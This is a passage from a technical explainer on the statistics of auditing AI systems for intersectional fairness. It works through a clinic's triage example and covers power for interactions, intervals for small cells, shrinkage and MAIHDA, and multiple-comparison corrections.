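Detecting the ratio interaction takes so many cases partly because 0.90 is close to 1, the value for no interaction. The rarity of misses in the reference group also matters, because that cell alone contributes almost half of *V*. VanderWeele and Knol report that the additive test is generally more powerful when both traits raise the risk and the interaction is positive, but the decision at hand should still determine the scale.

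The last column uses the simplest correction for multiple tests, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 100 tests, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.48, and (3.48 + 0.84)² is about 2.4 times (1.96 + 0.84)². The multiplier grows slowly after that, reaching only 4.2 for all 59,048 subgroups of ten traits. Small cells are a much bigger problem, since going from two traits to ten makes the average cell 256 times smaller.

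The evaluator has to guess the rates before testing, using a pilot or an earlier version of the system. The sample size should be based on the smallest effect that would change a decision. The clinic earlier set a limit of 1 point on the interaction, and distinguishing a 1-point interaction from none would take about 14,000 cases per cell.

### Does an interaction need 16 times the sample?

Statisticians often say that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect, which is a trait's effect averaged over everyone. Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. With *N* cases split equally among four cells, the estimate of a main effect compares two halves of the data and has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the spread of individual outcomes. The estimate of an interaction combines the four cells and has twice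 the standard error, 4σ/√*N*. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. The interaction is therefore four times smaller relative to its standard error, so it needs 4² = 16 times the sample.

The clinic's voice messages fit the assumption exactly. Voice transcription adds 3 points for first-language speakers and 5 for second-language speakers, so the average effect is 4 points and the interaction is 2. Detecting the average effect takes about 230 cases per cell, a sixteenth of the 3,700 needed to detect the interaction. The average effect of second-language writing is 3 points, so detecting the interaction takes only 9 times as many cases as detecting that effect.

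The factor depends on the size of the interaction relative to the main effect. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found that a trial with 80% power for its overall effect had 29% power for an interaction of the same size, and would need four times as many patients to reach 80% power for the interaction. If voice transcription harmed only second-language speakers, the interaction would be twice the average effect and the factor would be 1. The factor also depends on how the main effect is defined. Measured only among first-language speakers, the voice effect is 3 points and takes about 585 cases per cell to detect, which makes the factor about 6.

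The claim is most useful as a warning against looking for interactions in a test designed for average effects. With 230 cases per cell, the clinic would have only a 10% chance of detecting its interaction. If it got a significant result in the right direction, the estimate would average about 7 points, more than three times the true value, because only exaggerated estimates would reach significance.

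### The smallest disparity a subgroup can reveal

Evaluators who cannot collect more data can instead calculate the smallest disparity they could detect in a subgroup of a given size. Ferrara (2026) calls this the resolution limit in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. The table applies this idea to the clinic, assuming the evaluator knows the reference group's 2% rate exactly.

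| Urgent messages in the cell | Fewest misses that show a rate above 2% | Observed miss rate at that point | True miss rate that gives an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 20% |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 11% |
| 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 3.4% |

With 20 messages, the evaluator can reliably detect a higher miss rate only if it is about ten times the reference group's. A cell with three times the reference group's rate would usually go undetected.

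Some subgroups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call this the "no-power" zone in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. The minimum subgroup size depends on how common the outcome is. If a lender rejects half of all applicants, nine rejections in a subgroup of ten are enough to show a disadvantage at the 5% level. If it rejects 90% of applicants, a subgroup needs at least 35 members to show one, even if all of them are rejected.

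Because the clinic's misses are rare, a few can be enough to show that a small cell does worse than the reference group, but showing that a cell does better takes at least 183 messages, even with no misses.

### Groups that matter but are too small to verify

Himmelreich and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. Discrimination often affects narrow groups, such as Hungarian Roma looking for housing, so a fairness audit that uses only broad categories can overlook the people it is meant to protect. But narrower groups contain less data, and in a group of one person, a classifier's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

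They argue that an audit should not apply a lower standard to a group just because the group is small. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the population, as Kearns and colleagues do, breaks this rule. If an audit accepts weighted scores up to 0.01, a system can fail every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. The weighting can also reward an evaluator for collecting less data. If the clinic sampled equally from its four cells and used the shares in that sample as weights, the score of the 9% cell would rise from 0.12 to 1.0, even though the system treats those patients the same way.

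Himmelreich and colleagues propose a minimum level of performance for every group and two ways to test for it. The "optimist" test presumes that every group reaches the minimum until the data show otherwise, and the "pessimist" test presumes the opposite. The clinic's limit of 8% misses requires the system to catch at least 92% of urgent messages. In the smallest cell, it caught 91% of 200 urgent messages, for which their formula gives an interval from 87.7% to 94.3%. Because that interval includes 92%, the system would pass only the optimist test.

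They concede that the optimist's test may discourage data collection, because a developer with few cases is unlikely to fail. The pessimist's test looks better for deciding whether a system may handle urgent messages unsupervised, since it requires the developer to supply the evidence. Their formula is too inexact for small groups, though. It gives an interval of zero width for a group with no errors, so a single correctly sorted message would be enough for the group to pass. By an exact calculation, a group needs at least 36 messages without a miss for the evaluator to conclude, at the same level of confidence, that its miss rate is below 8%.

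An audit can exclude small groups, as New York City's Local Law 144 allows for categories below 2% of the data, but this works badly for combinations of traits. At most 50 cells can each hold 2% of the data, so an audit of ten two-valued traits would drop at least 974 of its 1,024 cells. A percentage is also the wrong kind of threshold, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases. In a dataset of a million messages, a 2% threshold would exclude a cell with 10,000 messages.

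A minimum number of cases makes more sense, but the right number depends on the question. For the clinic, 36 messages might be enough to show that a cell meets the 8% limit, while detecting the interaction takes 3,700 per cell. Ferrara and colleagues use a threshold without excluding any group. If either group in a comparison has fewer than 30 favourable or 30 unfavourable decisions, they switch to a test designed for small samples.

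These rules are more likely to exclude disadvantaged groups, which Himmelreich and colleagues note tend to be underrepresented in data. A group can therefore be small in the audit but large in the population. At the clinic, second-language speakers may have stopped dictating messages because the transcriptions were so poor. The evaluator should treat a subgroup without a clear result as unresolved, not as fair, and can collect more data, pool the subgroup with similar ones or look for evidence in how the system works. Listing the unresolved subgroups with their case counts at least lets readers see which groups the audit could not assess.

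### Filling the rare cells

The clinic's original 10,000 urgent messages arrived in natural proportions, with only 200 in the smallest cell. That sample gives about 93% power to detect the 7-point gap but 15% to detect the interaction. To reach 80% power for the interaction, the clinic would need about 96,000 urgent messages in the same proportions, or 14,700 if it sampled equally from the four cells.

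Oversampling a rare cell means collecting more cases from it than its natural share would supply. Oversampling only the smallest cell would not be enough for the clinic. Even with unlimited second-language voice messages, the power to detect the interaction would reach only about 60%, mainly because the first-language voice cell has only 800 messages. Oversampling also distorts the overall miss rate, which would appear to be 5% in a sample with equal cells. The evaluator has to weight each cell's miss rate by the cell's natural share to recover the true 2.8%.

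When testing a language model, the evaluator can fill every cell by writing each message in all four versions, as in the earlier test for failures that need both traits. This matched design makes the cells equal in size and removes much of the chance variation, because the four versions describe the same symptoms. For each message, the evaluator scores each version 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, adds the scores for the versions with both traits and with neither, and subtracts the scores for the two versions with one trait. The average of these results over all messages is the additive interaction.

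Testing each message in four versions can greatly reduce the number of runs. Suppose that neither trait ever prevents a miss and that, in any given message, at most one of them can cause a miss on its own. The interaction then comes only from the 2% of messages that the system misses only when both traits are present, and about 385 messages would be enough to detect it, which means 1,540 runs instead of 14,700. If misses in the four versions were unrelated, the evaluator would still need about 3,700 messages. Most real tests probably fall between these two cases, and a pilot can show where. The results also apply only to the kind of second-language writing the evaluator imitated, so it is worth checking some of them against real messages.

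Generated prompts make it easy to overstate the sample size. An evaluator could write one message about chest pain and produce 100 variants by changing the patient's name and the day of the week. If the system misunderstands the description of the pain, it may get all 100 wrong, but the evaluator has learned about only one case. The same applies to running a single prompt many times. Wong's repeated trials, for example, did not measure how the results vary between sets of symptoms.

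Statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the required sample:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose the clinic's evaluator fills a cell with 3,700 prompts, made from 74 templates with 50 variants each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the 3,700 prompts carry about as much information on the cell's miss rate as 630 independent ones. Adding variants would hardly help, because 74 templates can never be worth more than 740 independent prompts at that correlation. The evaluator would do better to write more templates.

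## Estimating failure rates in small subgroups

Some subgroups will have few test cases however carefully the evaluator plans the sample. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 10% in each of sixteen subgroups, and the evaluator tests 100 cases from each. The standard error of each measured rate is 3 points. On average, the lowest measured rate will be about 5% and the highest about 16%, a gap of 11 points even though the true rates are equal. In about one such audit in 20, the gap will be 15 points or more.

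### Why summary scores exaggerate differences

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six scores that reduce a set of group rates to one number, including the largest gap, the worst-to-best ratio and the variance. Sampling error tends to spread the measured rates further apart than the true ones, and these scores count the extra spread as disparity. When Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 simulated people among 5 to 150 equal-sized groups, all six scores were too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. An evaluator who compares 15 age groups and then 40 languages could therefore conclude that a system discriminates more by language, even if the true spread is the same.

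For the variance, the size of the bias has a simple formula:

expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error.

In the sixteen-group example, the true variance is zero, so the measured variance will be about 0.03², or 0.0009. The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the measured variance and replaces any negative result with zero. For the clinic's four miss rates, it lowers the standard deviation between cells only from 2.9 to 2.7 points, so most of that spread is real. More than four-fifths of the amount subtracted comes from the cell of 200 messages.

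The correction fails if the evaluator uses it unchanged with the bootstrap, a common way of getting confidence intervals. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the score for each. This resampling adds a second round of sampling error to the one already in the data, and the correction removes only one. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and found that 95% intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value. Intervals for a "double-corrected" version, which subtracts both rounds of error, contained it more than 99% of the time. When the groups' true performance differed, the intervals contained the true value 93–95% of the time with the double correction, 60–68% with the single correction and 10–15% with none.

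Correcting the variance estimate can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on the Adult dataset and compared its true positive rate across racial groups and across age groups, the smallest of which held 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero, which looks like clear evidence of disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

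This correction applies only to the variance. To check whether chance could explain the largest gap, an evaluator can repeat the sixteen-group exercise on the audit's own data. This involves giving every group the overall failure rate, simulating samples of the actual sizes, and counting how often the largest simulated gap is at least as large as the observed one.

### Intervals for few or no failures

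The confidence interval for a single cell's failure rate has to work when failures are rare. The usual textbook interval, the normal approximation, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is calculated from the measured rate, so the interval has zero width when no failures are observed, which is the same problem that Himmelreich and colleagues' formula has.

The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, with the standard error calculated at that rate. The exact (or Clopper–Pearson) interval does the same with exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before seeing the data, and updates it with the observed count. The prior in the table treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The last column shows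 how often each method's interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 5% and the cell had 25 cases.

| 95% interval | 0 failures in 25 | 6 in 25 | 18 in 200 | Coverage (25 cases, true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0–0% | 7.3–40.7% | 5.0–13.0% | 72% |
| Wilson | 0–13.3% | 11.5–43.4% | 5.8–13.8% | 97% |
| Exact | 0–13.7% | 9.4–45.1% | 5.4–13.9% | 99% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.1–13.2% | 11.6–43.6% | 5.8–13.8% | 97% |

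The normal approximation does badly because 28% of such samples contain no failures. The other three methods barely differ, even for 25 cases. The Wilson interval is a sensible default, and the exact interval suits an evaluator who must guarantee at least 95% coverage and can accept a wider range. For a quick check, the one-sided 95% upper limit after *n* cases without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, or 12% for 25 cases.

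The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, since redrawing from 25 successes always gives 25 successes. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) found that, for subgroups of hospital patients, both bootstrap intervals and normal intervals based on each subgroup's own variance contained the true value too rarely. Coverage was close to the stated level when they pooled the variance, estimating one value, σ², from all the subgroups and using σ²/*n* for each.

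Pooling the variance is risky when failure rates differ as much as the clinic's do. Most of the clinic's messages come from cells with low miss rates and therefore low variance. For the 9% cell, which matters most, the pooled variance would give a far too narrow interval of 6.7–11.3% instead of 5.0–13.0%.

### Shrinkage

An interval shows how little a small cell reveals but does nothing to improve the estimate. Shrinkage does, by pulling the cell's measured rate towards a value predicted from the rest of the data:

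shrunken rate = (failures + predicted rate × prior weight) / (cases + prior weight).

Suppose a cell has 6 failures in 25 cases, a raw rate of 24%, while a model fitted to all the cells predicts 9%. If the evaluator gives the prediction a prior weight of 50 cases, it counts as 50 earlier cases with 4.5 failures. The estimate is (6 + 4.5) / (25 + 50), or 14%. If the same raw rate came from 60 failures in 250 cases, the estimate would be 21.5%.

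The prior weight reflects how far true rates usually lie from their predictions. Here, a weight of 50 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Most methods estimate the weight from the data. It should be large if the measured rates vary around their predictions no more than sampling error would explain.

Shrinkage reduces noise but adds some bias. If the true rate in the cell of 25 is 9%, shrinkage lowers the typical error from 5.7 points to 1.9. If the true rate is 24%, the shrunken estimates average 14%, and shrinkage raises the typical error from 8.5 points to 10.4. In this example, the shrunken estimate is more accurate than the raw rate only when the true rate is between about 4% and 20%.

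### Bayesian models of subgroup rates

Shrinkage methods differ mainly in where the predicted rate comes from. The simplest adds a small constant to every count, which prevents division by zero in a ratio. But the ratio can depend heavily on the constant. If one cell has no failures and another of the same size has three, adding 1 to each count gives a ratio of 4, while adding 0.1 gives a ratio of 31.

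Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, proposed a hierarchical logistic regression, which works as follows:

1. A logistic regression predicts each cell's log-odds from its separate traits, with no interaction.
2. Each cell's true log-odds may depart from that prediction. The model treats the departures as draws from a bell curve centred on zero.
3. The data determine the width of the curve. If it is narrow, the model pulls cells strongly towards their predictions.
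4. The final estimate for each cell is an average over all plausible settings of the model, weighted by how well each fits the data.

They tested it on the Adult census data, where subgroups defined by gender, nationality and race had as few as 5 people, and on records from COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The hierarchical model was never the best at predicting rates in held-out data, but it was the only one that beat both the raw rates and simple smoothing in all eight comparisons.

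Foulds and colleagues also estimated ε, the logarithm of the largest ratio between cells, from 1% of each dataset. They measured error against the median of all the models' estimates from the full data, so a low error partly reflects agreement with the other models. On Adult, the average error was 2.1 with raw rates and 0.34 with the hierarchical model. On COMPAS, the hierarchical model reduced the error only from 0.54 to 0.39, while an ordinary Bayesian logistic regression with no interaction reduced it to 0.21. The researchers had also merged the smallest racial categories, which removed some of the cells that are hardest to estimate.

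Worst-case scores can still be biased upward under a Bayesian model. Foulds and colleagues found that calculating ε separately for each plausible set of rates, then taking the median, sometimes gave a value far from the truth. Averaging the rates before calculating ε once worked better. As with the bootstrap, the bias probably arises because each draw scatters the rates again and the score depends on the most extreme ones.

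Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues used a simpler Bayesian method in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019). It gives each cell the same prior but shares no other information between cells. On synthetic data with six subgroups, one of which made up only 5% of the data, this method had a smaller error than the bootstrap or a smoothed estimate at every sample size. The bootstrap did slightly worse than the smoothed estimate on small samples because some redraws contained hardly anyone from the rare subgroup.

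Their results for Adult show the limits of estimating each cell alone. They report an ε of about 8.1 for false positive rates across gender, age and race, which means the highest rate is some 3,400 times the lowest. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the lowest estimate must have been below 0.03%, and a few hundred people are far too few to establish a rate that low.

### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues' main method also predicts each cell's rate from its traits, but lets the data decide which cells deserve a term of their own. The evaluator:

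1. calculates the raw rate in every cell;
2. describes each cell by its separate traits, by an indicator for that exact combination and, if useful, by other facts such as the average number of earlier hospital visits;
3. fits a linear regression to the raw rates, giving larger cells more weight and adding a penalty (called the lasso) that grows with the size of the coefficients;
4. chooses the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back a tenth of the data and checking which setting predicts it best.

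The regression reproduces the raw rates when there is no penalty and gives every cell the same rate when the penalty is very strong. At intermediate strengths, a combination keeps its own term only if that term improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

The researchers tested this on records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals, using a model that predicted readmission within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true rates, and drew 20 samples of 5,000. They divided patients by race, age and gender into 32 subgroups. Eight of these had fewer than 10 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

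Across six performance measures, structured regression and two older shrinkage methods were much more accurate than raw rates, especially in cells of 25 or fewer. The older methods are James–Stein estimation, which pulls every cell towards the overall average by the same proportion, and empirical Bayes, which pulls small cells more than large ones. Structured regression tended to do best in small cells, though the three were close. Its main advantage is that it provides confidence intervals, which were about as reliable as the standard ones and up to 20% narrower.

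Herlihy and colleagues also test for interaction by checking whether a regression with interaction terms fits significantly better than one with only the separate traits. They applied this test to 4,282 audio clips transcribed by five commercial speech-recognition systems. When they treated every clip as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender (p below 0.001). But the clips came from only 105 speakers, and when they averaged the error rates for each speaker, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the results. They considered the second analysis safer, but noted that it doesn't rule out an interaction. Evaluators who write many prompts from a few templates have the same problem, because prompts that share a template aren't independent.

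The test can also produce false positives. In one of four partly synthetic datasets, the outcome depended only on the patient's number of diagnoses, yet the test found a highly significant interaction between age and race. It was correct in the other three.

### MAIHDA

Multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, or MAIHDA, comes from public health and treats each cell as a setting that people share, much as education researchers treat schools. Prior, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement*, describe two models:

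1. The first model leaves out the traits. It splits the variation in outcomes into variance between cells and variance among individuals within them. The between-cell share of the total shows how much a person's cell reveals about that person's outcome.
2. The second model adds the separate traits. They explain part of the between-cell variance, and the researcher reads what remains as interaction.

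The proportional change in variance is the fraction of the first model's between-cell variance that disappears in the second. If it is 80%, the separate effects explain 80% of the differences between cells and interaction accounts for 20%. The second model also estimates, with shrinkage, how far each cell departs from the sum of the separate effects. Prior and colleagues applied the method to 90,744 London pupils aged 11 and 71,321 aged 16, in 144 cells, and found that the separate effects accounted for most of the differences between cells.

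The more traditional alternative, a fixed-effect model, estimates a separate coefficient for every interaction without shrinkage. Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, compared the two models in nearly 3,000 simulated datasets. They based the true scores on a physics test, scored from 0 to 100, that was taken by 5,955 American students in 20 groups defined by race, gender and whether a parent had a degree.

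| | Fixed-effect model | MAIHDA |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, 500 students in total | 5.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Average error, 1,000 students | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Average error, 5,000 students | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Error for the smallest group (about 4 of 500 students) | 9.3 points | 4.9 points |

MAIHDA had the smaller error in 56 of 60 comparisons. With 500 students, its estimates for a group of five were about as accurate as the fixed-effect model's estimates for a group of 20. The outcomes were test scores, not yes-or-no failures, but Van Dusen and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of yes-or-no health outcomes in which none of the seven methods beat MAIHDA. They also cite a simulation in which MAIHDA produced fewer false interactions than a fixed-effect model.

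The remaining variance can make an interaction look small, because MAIHDA measures each cell against effects averaged over all the cells, while the additive interaction used so far measures effects from the reference group. Lizotte and colleagues and Evans and colleagues have argued in print over what these averages represent. If the clinic's four true rates count equally, the best additive fit is 1.5%, 4.5%, 5.5% and 8.5%. Every cell, including the 9% one, is only half a percentage point off. Interaction would therefore account for just 4% of the variance between cells, although the additive interaction is 2 points. An evaluator who has set a tolerance in percentage points should calculate the interaction from the estimated rates, not judge it by the variance share.

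The clinic's four cells are also too few for the method. Van Dusen and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 20, because the model has to estimate a variance from the cells.

### When shrinkage hides the harm

A harmful interaction makes a subgroup fail more often than its separate traits predict. Shrinking the subgroup's estimated failure rate towards a model without interaction makes the subgroup look better than it is. The effect is greatest in the smallest subgroups, where there is too little data to detect the error.

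In the earlier example, a cell with a true failure rate of 24% produced 6 failures in 25 cases, exactly the expected number. The shrunken estimate was 14%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 23%. The interval excludes the true rate because the method's prior treated a rate of 24% as very unlikely.

Van Dusen and colleagues' simulation shows the same bias. In groups of fewer than ten people, MAIHDA's estimates were consistently too low, mostly because the smallest group, Black women whose parents had no degree, had a true score higher than the sum of the separate effects. The bias would make a group whose true score was lower than its traits predicted look better than it was.

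MAIHDA was visibly less accurate for only two of the 20 groups, white women with a graduate parent and white Hispanic women without one. If all 20 groups count equally, these two also have the largest interactions, with true scores 3.1 points below and 2.5 points above the sum of the separate effects, respectively. MAIHDA's extra error for these groups was at most 0.4 points.

The choice of scale makes estimating small subgroups' failure rates harder, because "no interaction" means different things in different models. Structured regression adds effects on the rate scale, while Foulds and colleagues' model adds them on the log-odds scale. For IBM's face classifier in *Gender Shades*, predicting the error rate for darker women from the other three groups' rates gives 19% on the rate scale and 78% on the log-odds scale. The measured rate was 34.7%. With a small sample, shrinkage would have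 pulled that rate down on the rate scale and up on the log-odds scale.

Raw rates in tiny cells are often worse than shrunken estimates, and evaluators who distrust raw rates tend to drop the cells or merge them into "other", which hides the harm completely. Shrinkage also weakens as data accumulate. With a prior weight of 50, a 15-point excess appears as 5 points in a cell of 25 cases, 12 in a cell of 200 and 14 in a cell of 1,000. If interactions are common, a model that estimates its own prior weight will also shrink less, but this doesn't help with one very bad cell among many ordinary ones, because the ordinary cells determine the weight.

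An evaluator can find out how serious the problem is by adding an interaction to simulated data. The simulation keeps the audit's real cell sizes and separate effects but makes one cell worse by the smallest amount that would matter. The evaluator then runs the whole analysis on many such datasets. If it rarely detects the added harm, then finding no harm of that size in the real data is weak evidence that none exists. Repeating the simulation with a model on another scale shows how much the result depends on the choice of scale.

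The evaluator should also list each cell's case count, raw rate and Wilson interval beside the shrunken estimate. A large difference between the raw and shrunken rates, as with 24% and 14%, is a reason to collect more cases from that cell. The shrunken rates are better for ranking many cells or describing the general pattern, and some researchers use them instead of correcting for multiple tests. The raw count deserves more weight when the evaluator is deciding whether a particular cell is safe.

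### When a model hardly ever gives a usable answer

A large test can still leave almost no data on the behaviour of interest. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, April 2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on multiple-choice questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One set of questions combined race with gender, and the other combined race with socioeconomic status. Half the questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer was "unknown". For example, a Black man and a white woman approach the narrator, and the model is asked which of them wanted to buy drugs.

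Five of the six models chose "unknown" for at least 99% of these questions in the race and gender set. At 99%, only about 26 of the 2,616 questions get any other answer. The benchmark has up to 30 combinations of race and gender, so there is less than one informative answer per combination on average.

The fairness metrics gave contradictory results. Subgroup unfairness, which multiplies each gap by the group's share of the data, was close to perfect for every model, at 0.01 or less. Differential fairness (ε) was infinite for three models because at least one group received no favourable answers while another received some. Two models had a perfect ε of zero only because they gave no informative answers. Llama 3 was the only model with a finite, non-zero ε, and it was right just 24% of the time.

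Smoothing would have made every ε finite, but with so few answers, the result would have depended mostly on the smoothing constant. Boufaied and colleagues conclude that the metrics provide little information about fairness when models nearly always abstain.

Asking the same questions repeatedly uncovered some of the missing behaviour. The researchers asked each model a sample of questions from both sets, 20 times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one stereotyped answer. Of 112 negative questions without enough information, Llama 3 gave a stereotyped answer at least once to all 112, Gemma 3 and the two Gemini models to between 9 and 12, GPT-4o to 5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to none. This count shows that a model sometimes gives stereotyped answers but not that it favours them, because more repetitions can only raise the count and it leaves out errors that go against the stereotype.

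On the questions that did contain the answer, the models rarely abstained, yet ε was still infinite for five of the six models in the race and gender set. The scoring seems to be the cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 93% of these questions correctly, but about 98% of its answers other than "unknown" counted as stereotyped. This is possible only if the correct answer to nearly every question counted as stereotyped, which left very few favourable answers to compare.

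The study also reports that five models did better on race and gender questions whose answers contradicted a stereotype. That finding is doubtful because the published accuracy figures for those questions are identical to the bias scores for all six models. This looks like a copying error. Boufaied and colleagues give confidence intervals for accuracy, but not for the subgroup metrics, where they had the least data. Reporting the number of informative answers for each combination would have shown readers which comparisons had any data.

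## Correcting for many comparisons

An evaluator who tests many subgroups can limit false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test. How much stronger depends on which tests the evaluator corrects as a group, and on whether a single false finding would do damage or damage would come only if a large share of the findings were false.

### Which tests belong together

A family of tests is the set over which the evaluator counts errors, and its size can affect whether a result counts as a finding. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, re-examined a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. They sorted its 40 comparisons into four families, one of which covered 15 events after treatment, including death. The p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of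 tests, so this result would count as a finding in a family of up to five tests but fails in the family of 15, where the cut-off is 0.0033.

No formula gives the right family of tests. Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that it depends on the purpose of the study. They criticise analyses that put every regression coefficient into one family, as if the effects of age and sex were comparable to those of a chemical. A workable rule for an audit is to use one family per decision. If the clinic will use its results to choose which subgroups' messages a nurse reviews, the family includes every test that could lead to a review, but not a test of whether the system runs slowly at night.

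Whoever relies on the results should choose the family of tests before seeing those results, with advice from someone who knows the traits. For the clinic's system, that means the clinic or a regulator, because a developer could hide a harm by adding needless tests. A p-value of 0.004 passes in a family of ten, where the cut-off is 0.005. If the developer adds ten tests of traits that nobody suspects, such as the patient's birth month, the cut-off falls to 0.0025 and the same p-value no longer passes. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* objects to correction because it makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests someone ran.

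*A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) derives the size of the correction from incentives. In the model, a regulator sets the rules for a researcher who profits from each positive finding. If every extra test costs as much as the first, the researcher has no undue reason to add tests, and no correction is necessary. If all costs are fixed, as when someone searches existing data for subgroups, the regulator should divide the significance level by the number of tests. With the real costs of drug trials, the model gives levels of 3.2% per test for two tests and 2.6% for three, and the level never falls below 1.4%.

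Subgroup audits of AI systems are close to the fixed-cost case, since testing another subgroup costs almost nothing once the messages are labelled. But a developer that audits its own product profits from finding no harm. The argument therefore supports strict correction when a developer claims that a system works well for some subgroup, but not equally strict correction for evidence that the system fails for one.

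### Five treatments of the same ten p-values

Suppose the clinic records five yes-or-no traits, which make ten pairs. For each pair, the evaluator tests whether the system misses urgent messages with both traits more often than those with none of the five. The table lists the p-values in order, with each method's cut-off at the 5% level.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
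|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
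| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Findings | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Without correction, the evaluator reports the six p-values below 0.05. If no pair had a real gap and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%.

The Bonferroni method compares every p-value with 0.05/10 and yields two findings. It keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding, at or below 5%, because the chance of at least one of several events cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, here 10 × 0.005. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) write in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that the method implicitly assumes independent tests, but this inequality holds however the tests are related.

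*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a method with the same guarantee and more power. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. Here the fourth p-value, 0.016, exceeds 0.05/7, so there are three findings. To see why the guarantee still holds, suppose that four of the ten null hypotheses are true. The chance that any of those four has a p-value of 0.05/4 or less is at most 5%. If none does, the procedure stops by the time it reaches the first of them, because at least four hypotheses then remain and the cut-off is at most 0.05/4.

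Holm concludes that this version should always replace Bonferroni's. In one of Holm's examples, with ten tests, four with large effects and two with moderate ones, it detects both moderate effects 56.5% of the time, against 43.9% for Bonferroni. But it cannot produce narrower confidence intervals, so an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that ten intervals are all correct still needs Bonferroni's wider ones.

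Benjamini and Hochberg instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings (counted as zero when there are none). The evaluator starts from the largest p-value and moves up the table until one is at or below its rank times 0.005. The first to pass is 0.024, so it and the four smaller ones are findings. Testing ten hypotheses at a cut-off of 0.024 produces at most 0.24 false alarms on average, which is 4.8% of five findings. Raising the cut-off to 0.04 would add a sixth finding but allow 0.4 false alarms, which is 6.7% of six.

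That 5% is an average over many audits. In a single audit with five findings, the share of false ones is either 0% or at least 20%. If no subgroup has a real gap, the method also keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but that protection weakens once some gaps are real. Adding tests of gaps already known to be large then makes it easier for other results to count as findings, whereas under Bonferroni extra tests make it harder. Ten such tests would move 0.04 to rank 16 of 20, where the cut-off is exactly 0.04, and make it a finding.

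The Benjamini–Yekutieli method divides the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.93. It controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests, but here it yields only one finding. Holm's method is a better choice for these data because it yields three findings and also controls the false discovery rate under any dependence. It controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence, and any procedure that controls that rate also controls the false discovery rate, as Benjamini and Hochberg note. The Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-offs become higher than Holm's mainly in large families with many real effects. With 738 tests, as in the audits by Rahul and colleagues, they are higher from about the eighth smallest p-value.

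### Overlapping subgroups

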